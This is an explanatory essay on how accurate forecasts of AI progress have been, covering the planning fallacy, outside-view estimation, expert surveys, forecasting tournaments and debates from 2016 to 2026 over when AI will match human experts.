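Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would match human abilities. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. The mathematician I. J. Good's predictions stayed within this range for over a decade. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. Muehlhauser records that Good named 1978 in a 1962 paper, 16 years ahead, and about 1994 in a 1970 paper, 24 years ahead.

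Experts' and non-experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were similar. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. This shows how widely each group's dates were spread, but not how accurate they were. Human-level AI had not arrived when Armstrong and colleagues wrote, so they could not tell which group's dates were closer to the truth. They could only say that the experts had not converged on an answer and that the predictions that had already failed resembled those whose dates had not yet passed.

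*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with expertise in the particular technology were no more accurate than those without it. Wise also found that people predicted a technology's effects less accurately than the technology itself, as Hinton did in his forecast about radiologists.

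The AI predictions also come from a narrow sample, as Muehlhauser warned. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched for them, and the institute had close ties to two of the three groups that supplied most of the predictions he examined. Muehlhauser suspects that a search among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different predictions. The tendency to predict a date about 20 years away may therefore be common only in a few groups, not among AI researchers in general.

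#### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 are unusual because so many came from one person and fell due together. An assessment he commissioned scored them 102 out of 108, but independent volunteers judged 27% true and 15% weakly true, a total of 42%. Excluding the 11% of statements the volunteers could not classify raises that total to about 48%. They were fairly lenient about dates, since they could accept anything that had come true by 2011. A second group of volunteers, whose work was less carefully controlled, judged 57% false or weakly false.

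Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model, which extended the exponential growth of computing power, deserved more trust than his judgement. They thought his score supported the model. But Kurzweil believed that 94% of his predictions had come true, so he had little reason to ask what went wrong with the rest.

### The planning fallacy

Forecasts of later progress depend on how long the developer's own work will take, which makes them prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate that time. In the best-known study of this tendency, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took about 55, and only three in ten finished by the date they had given. When asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as possible, they predicted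 49 days on average, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date.

The students had presumably missed deadlines before. In a further experiment, remembering earlier assignments did not help on its own, because people tend to treat each past delay as a special case. The forecasts lost their bias only when students also had to explain how those experiences applied to the current assignment. Observers, by contrast, overestimated how long other people's assignments would take.

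Large computer projects overrun, as theses do. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 of them and found that they cost an average of 27% more than planned. One in six had an average cost overrun of 200% and an average schedule overrun of almost 70%. In a 2023 book, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner used a larger collection of projects and put the average cost overrun for information technology at 73%. In that collection, 18% of the projects went over budget by at least half, with an average overrun of 447%.

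Most projects did better than these averages. If 18% of projects overran by 447% and the average for all of them was 73%, the other 82% must have cost about 9% less than planned, on average. A manager who ran five such projects would have a 37% chance of avoiding the large overruns entirely (0.82⁵). That manager would believe the firm's estimates were sound, much as a few dozen ordinary orders made R1 look more complete than it was. Some builders of difficult systems also finish on time, as McDermott did with R1.

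### Correcting an estimate with the outside view

The usual remedy is the outside view, which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar past projects rather than from the details of the current one. Suppose the developer in Leeds expects the program to be able to read doctors' prescriptions in 24 months. The firm has records of ten similar projects. It abandoned one, and the other nine took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.0 times as long as originally estimated. Multiplying these figures by 24 months gives the following forecast.

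| Time from now | Chance that the program reads prescriptions |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 20% |
| 36 months | 50% |
| 48 months | 80% |
| 72 months | 90% |

The work has a one in five chance of being finished by the developer's own date and a one in ten chance of never being finished. A customer who needs the program in two years can't rely on having it by then.

The developer may still know something that makes this project different. For example, an early version may already read neatly written prescriptions. If such a result is three times as common in projects that finish on time as in those that don't, the probability of finishing in 24 months rises from 20% (odds of 2:8) to 43% (6:8). To justify 90% confidence, the developer would need evidence 36 times as common in projects that finish on time, and few early results are that informative.

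The same method can forecast how well a system generalises. In Yu and colleagues' review of 86 radiology algorithms, about half scored at least 0.05 lower on outside data, and about a quarter scored at least 0.10 lower. A developer whose program scores 0.92 on in-house data can therefore expect about an even chance of 0.87 or less at another hospital, and about a one in four chance of 0.82 or less. The calculation takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the program beyond its score.

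But ten projects are a small sample, and the answer depends on which projects count as similar. Armstrong and colleagues complain that forecasters rarely justify this choice. They found it hard to defend Kurzweil's decision to put the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing into one accelerating trend. They think even the Dartmouth organisers were using an outside view, because making a machine use language looked like the problems the organisers had already solved. Dreyfus also used an outside view, and his comparison with AI's earlier disappointments predicted the next few years much better. He would have had few such cases to use in 1956, when the field was new.

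### When experts judge well

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared studies of many professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers performed poorly. He attributed the difference mainly to their tasks. Experts tend to do well when they see similar cases repeatedly, get feedback, and work with things that stay the same while they study them. It also helps when they can divide a problem into parts and everyone expects some errors.

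Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of fire commanders, agreed in a 2009 paper that people can develop reliable intuition if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence does not show whether these conditions hold.

The two kinds of forecast that AI developers make meet these conditions to very different degrees.

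| Condition | Forecast of reach | Forecast of later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One forecast for each new site | A handful in a career |
| Quick feedback | Hours or weeks, once someone runs a test | Years, or never if the project ends early |
| Stable conditions | The program stays the same, though the sites differ | Methods, staff and budgets all change |

The developer in Leeds could become good at forecasting how well the program will work in new warehouses by writing down, before each installation, the share of slips it should read correctly, then comparing this with the result. By the sixth warehouse, the developer would probably have learned to ask whether the slips are filled in with pencil. Developers who never hear how their program performs after selling it can't learn this way, however many sites they supply. Learning from results is harder in medicine, because a hospital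 may need months or years to find out which patients had the disease.

A developer can also get plenty of feedback on a system but little on forecasts about it. McDermott saw R1's faulty layouts within hours and became very good at correcting its rules, but he had hardly any practice at estimating what share of the rules was still missing, and he got that estimate wrong.

Developers get much less practice at forecasting later progress than weather forecasters do at their work. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can check 3,650 forecasts in ten years, while a developer making consecutive two-year forecasts can check only five. By the fifth, the methods that made the first one wrong may be out of use. The developer could get more practice by forecasting in monthly steps, starting with next month's error rate on pencilled slips, and would have two dozen results by the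 time a two-year forecast fell due. Armstrong and colleagues add that experts are often better at building a simple model than at making the forecast themselves, so a developer may forecast better by writing down a formula and following it.

### Optimism and overconfidence

The students who underestimated how long their theses would take were optimistic, while the observers who overestimated how long other people's assignments would take were pessimistic. Either kind of forecaster can be overconfident. Suppose an optimist gives a 95% chance to claims of which 70% come true, and a sceptic gives a 5% chance to claims of which 30% come true. Both have a Brier score of 0.27. The optimist could have improved this to 0.21 by saying 70%, and the sceptic could have done the same by saying 30%.

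The scored collections contain more evidence that forecasters were overconfident about exact dates than that they were optimistic. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that most forecasts were wrong, but that events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. This comparison probably misses some optimism, because an event that never happened has no date and can't count as late.

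Good gave ranges as well as dates, so his forecasts can be checked for overconfidence as well as optimism. In 1959 he estimated 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years. Both ranges ended before any such machine existed, so his dates were too early and his ranges too narrow. John McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a range wide enough to avoid overconfidence but too wide to help anyone plan a research programme.

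Optimism and overconfidence need different corrections. Adding a few years to every date reduces optimism but not overconfidence, and it makes a pessimistic forecast worse. Many forecasts about AI made since 2016 proved too slow, so later dates would have made them less accurate. Giving a wider range of dates helps whether a forecast is too early or too late, though a developer who needs money for a project has good reason to prefer a single early date.

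## When AI advanced further than forecast

In 2014 WIRED asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, when a program would beat a top professional without a head start. He guessed about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, about eight years earlier than Coulom had forecast. Since then, forecasts about general-purpose models have often underestimated progress too.

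### Skills learned from predicting text

In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. OpenAI tested it, without further training, on translating, summarising and answering questions about a passage. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, because recognising the task helps to predict the next word. For example, a page that quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English demonstrates translation.

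GPT-2 did as well on reading comprehension as three of four older systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 example questions. It translated French into English badly, scoring 11.5 on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Even this surprised its developers, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages from the training data. They then found about 10 megabytes of French left in the 40 gigabytes of text. They accurately judged that GPT-2 was still far from usable for such tasks.

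GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI expected larger models to be better at learning a task from a few examples, and GPT-3 was. Given a few worked sums, it answered every two-digit addition correctly, along with 80% of three-digit additions but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version one-thirteenth the size answered only about half of the two-digit sums correctly. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

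GPT-3 could also write very simple programs, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. When OpenAI later tested it on 164 short programming problems, it solved none, while a smaller model of the same type, trained further on public code, solved 28.8%. A forecast in 2020 that GPT-3's successors would be useful programmers within a few years would have been right, even though GPT-3 itself was not one.

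Many earlier researchers assumed that people would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine, according to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026). Language models start with nothing like a dictionary. Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people". Hinton was right about this method, which Lenat had dismissed in 1995.

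"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, warned that making models larger might eventually run into the limits of training them only to predict text. The warning was reasonable, because developers have since added other kinds of training, such as rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. But it gave little indication of how much language models would advance over the next six years.

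### From Go to mathematics and proteins

In January 2016 DeepMind wrote that the methods behind AlphaGo were general-purpose and that it hoped to extend them one day to problems from climate modelling to disease. This forecast was about the methods rather than AlphaGo itself, which only ever played Go.

| Program | Reused from earlier game programs | New for this task |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 (chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi) | Neural networks that guide a search, trained by self-play | A separately trained network for each game |
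| AlphaFold 2, 2020 (protein structure) | Little beyond general experience with neural networks | A new type of network, trained on known structures |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 (multiplying tables of numbers) | AlphaZero's method | A way to turn the problem into a game |
| AlphaProof, 2024 (proofs) | AlphaZero's method | A language model, and a proof language that a computer can check |

AlphaTensor reused the method most directly, by treating matrix multiplication as a game. The game starts with a block of numbers that represents the multiplication, and each move subtracts a simple piece. It ends when only zeros are left, and the number of moves equals the number of individual multiplications needed. For one kind of arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, when the best known method took 49.

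Like the expert-system shell EMYCIN, AlphaZero started each new subject with a general-purpose engine but no knowledge of the subject. EMYCIN's users spent months questioning experts to supply that knowledge, while AlphaZero acquired it by playing millions of games against itself. Self-play removed the need to question experts, but only for subjects with exact rules and a clear score.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape a protein folds into, scored a median of about 92 out of 100 in the main international contest in 2020. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, rather than by playing against itself. DeepMind was right that it could move from games to science, but AlphaFold is weak evidence that the game-playing method would transfer.

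Good play within a domain can also hide gaps. In 2023 an amateur won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a much stronger Go program built on DeepMind's published methods. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones, a plan a human opponent would have noticed.

Methods have often generalised further than trained systems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to improve translation. It also worked for predicting text and generating images. Its inventors had expected some of this, and *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) describes plans to extend it to images, audio and video. Reasoning models followed a similar course, since developers first refined them on school mathematics and simple programming.

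### General-purpose models and specialised ones

General-purpose models have also taken over work that recently needed specialised systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini scored 35 the next year, which was enough for gold. The model read the problems in English and finished within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. An experimental OpenAI model reached the same score.

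Google specially prepared Gemini by giving it a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. But adding material to a general model takes far less work than building AlphaProof did.

Specialised models still have a role in biology. When OpenAI used its general-purpose models to design new proteins in November 2026, it relied on specialised models for some steps.

Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Most of these are specialised systems from start-ups that add their own software for the task, but Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind.

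The general models remain uneven, however. Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor". GPT-6 can do a far wider range of tasks than any system developers had in the 1980s, but a developer still has to test each new use.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 169 people to forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in one of these fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

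| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the outcomes weren't independent, because better language models would raise all four scores together. Both groups may therefore have made one large mistake, underestimating language models, that affected all four forecasts.

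Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

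Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Most of the questions concerned things that changed slowly or dramatic events that didn't happen. Superforecasters probably do well elsewhere because they usually expect little to change, a habit that would have hurt their forecasts of AI benchmarks.

Forecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier set of contests. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on the MATH benchmark, where the best model then got about 7%. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the contests' second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

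### What researchers told surveys

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as writing simple Python programs and folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later. The researchers had implicitly expected about 9 of the tasks to be possible by then, and he judged that 10 were. Text and programming had advanced faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

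The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore calculated that the score would have worsened to 0.27 if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected it to take two thirds as long, so there was no sign of general optimism or pessimism. But someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers were good at predicting how many tasks AI would accomplish, but this score gives little evidence that they knew which ones. Levermore's method may have made their score worse, because he rounded many of their probabilities down.

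The errors have since grown in both directions. The median forecast in 2016 gave robots an even chance of matching people at folding laundry by about the end of 2021, but they still can't do it at human speed. The same researchers gave AI an even chance of posing and proving theorems good enough for leading journals within 50 years. AI has now done the proving part about 40 years early. Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are easy for computers and vice versa, would have predicted this pattern better than the survey did.

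*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that repeated some of the earlier survey's questions. The forecast date for an AI-written bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level AI hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, the date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance. Researchers had apparently become more impressed by language models without concluding that human-level AI was any closer.

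Small changes in a survey question can shift the answers by decades. In 2016, researchers who were asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing chose a year about 40 years away, but those who were asked how likely it was within 40 years said 30%. A survey median is therefore a rough indication of opinion, and a difference of a few years between two surveys means little.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each, in 27 years, or about 2050. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert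 AI Panel* (2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium problem, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, he and even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved one of these problems. He mocks people who once denied that AI could do such things and now say that nobody ever denied it. The surveys make it much easier to show how unexpected the result was.

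### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened by October 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
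|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contest problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
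| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a Millennium problem | Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd forecast higher scores on the two tests than most forecasters did, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two main reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he misjudged how percentage scores grow. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and at the same rate it would go from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

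He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Todd scored his own forecasts and had argued publicly that AI would advance quickly, so he had a reason to emphasise the surprises. But the figures in the table are easy to check. A larger weakness is that they cover only 18 months of unusually fast progress, when anyone who always predicts rapid change would seem accurate.

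Even in that period, AI advanced more slowly than in one prominent forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might overtake people at everything during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

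### Company leaders and other builders

Todd found that people would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. This is only a small error in months, but it can mean that the work took three times as long as promised. Fye and colleagues' rule allows an error of 30%, so a six-month forecast has to come true within about eight months to count as accurate.

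AI Forecast Ledger, an unsigned website that grades well-known predictions, is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 it tracks. It marked the olympiad gold medal as a hit, and four predictions as misses:

- Hinton's, that radiologists would become obsolete;
- that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
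- that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site chooses the loudest predictions, so its 20% hit rate is probably lower than a fair sample would give. Its results also differ from Todd's assessment because it gives no credit for forecasts that come true late. At least one forecast that missed its date has now nearly come true. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that many companies and teams have now basically reached the point where AI writes all their code.

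Narayanan's main argument is that AI writing the code has not made software output explode or programmers obsolete, though many people had expected both a year earlier. Teams release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. Company leaders predicted AI's abilities more accurately than its effects, as Hinton did with radiologists.

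Company leaders also have evidence from unreleased models that outsiders can't see. OpenAI won its olympiad gold with an unreleased model, so in June 2025 some of its staff had evidence about the result that no superforecaster could have seen. Executives who have watched an unreleased model pass a test and predict that AI will pass it within six months are partly reporting a result they have already seen. Outsiders can reasonably pay attention to such a forecast, but it doesn't show that the executives have good judgement about the next five years. Executives also gain from predicting early dates, even without such evidence, because they need customers and investors.

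Nearly all the forecasts that Todd scored were about future progress in general models, which companies could bring about by training new models, spending billions of dollars on computing and working directly on missing skills. By contrast, a developer who says that a hospital's sepsis model will work at another hospital is forecasting how well one finished program will generalise. OpenAI's success with mathematics is therefore little reason to trust a claim that a particular program will work unchanged somewhere new, though it is more reason to doubt claims that general models will never acquire some skill.

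### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

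He argues in part that AI is already speeding up AI research. He cites METR's study of Anthropic and Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel found the progress in mathematics more convincing. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI does best, because researchers can check results by measurement and make progress by patiently combining known ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory.

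Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is deciding what to measure, because a model can learn to score well on a poor measure without becoming more useful. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. He expects progress in AI research to improve AI at everything else, because methods like the transformer spread far beyond their first use.

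Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interview of 27 November 2026). His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI can keep speeding up AI research for long if the supply of computers and real-world data stays about the same.

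Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much faster each round of improvements makes research and how much more work the next round needs. As an invented example, suppose the first round takes a year and each round makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each round also needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the rounds take 1 year, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and any number of them fit into five years. If each round needs twice as much work as the last, it takes a third longer, and progress slows down. Erdil argues that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that the speed-up would last through many rounds.

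Patel extrapolates from one domain to another, as IBM did when it expected Watson's skill at quizzes to carry over to medicine. Patel's forecast has better support, because AI is already doing much of the new work. But testing a new way to train a large model may take weeks on thousands of processors, whereas a computer can check a proof with little computation. Erdil's lower estimate allows for this difference.

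Erdil has changed his mind too. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists his reasons at the time, including slow progress in common sense, everyday physical tasks and acting independently over long periods. The milestones differ slightly, but his date seems to have moved about 15 years closer in less than two years. Lenat and Musk kept moving their dates later, which suggested they had misjudged the work. A large move in the other direction suggests that Erdil's earlier estimate was too late, but not that Patel's new one is right.

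Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the same interview, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. If it happens, Erdil's 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64 and Kokotajlo's will get less than 0.25 (lower is better). If it doesn't, Erdil's will get 0.04 and Kokotajlo's more than 0.25. Some of Erdil's other forecasts can be checked sooner. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, and that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.
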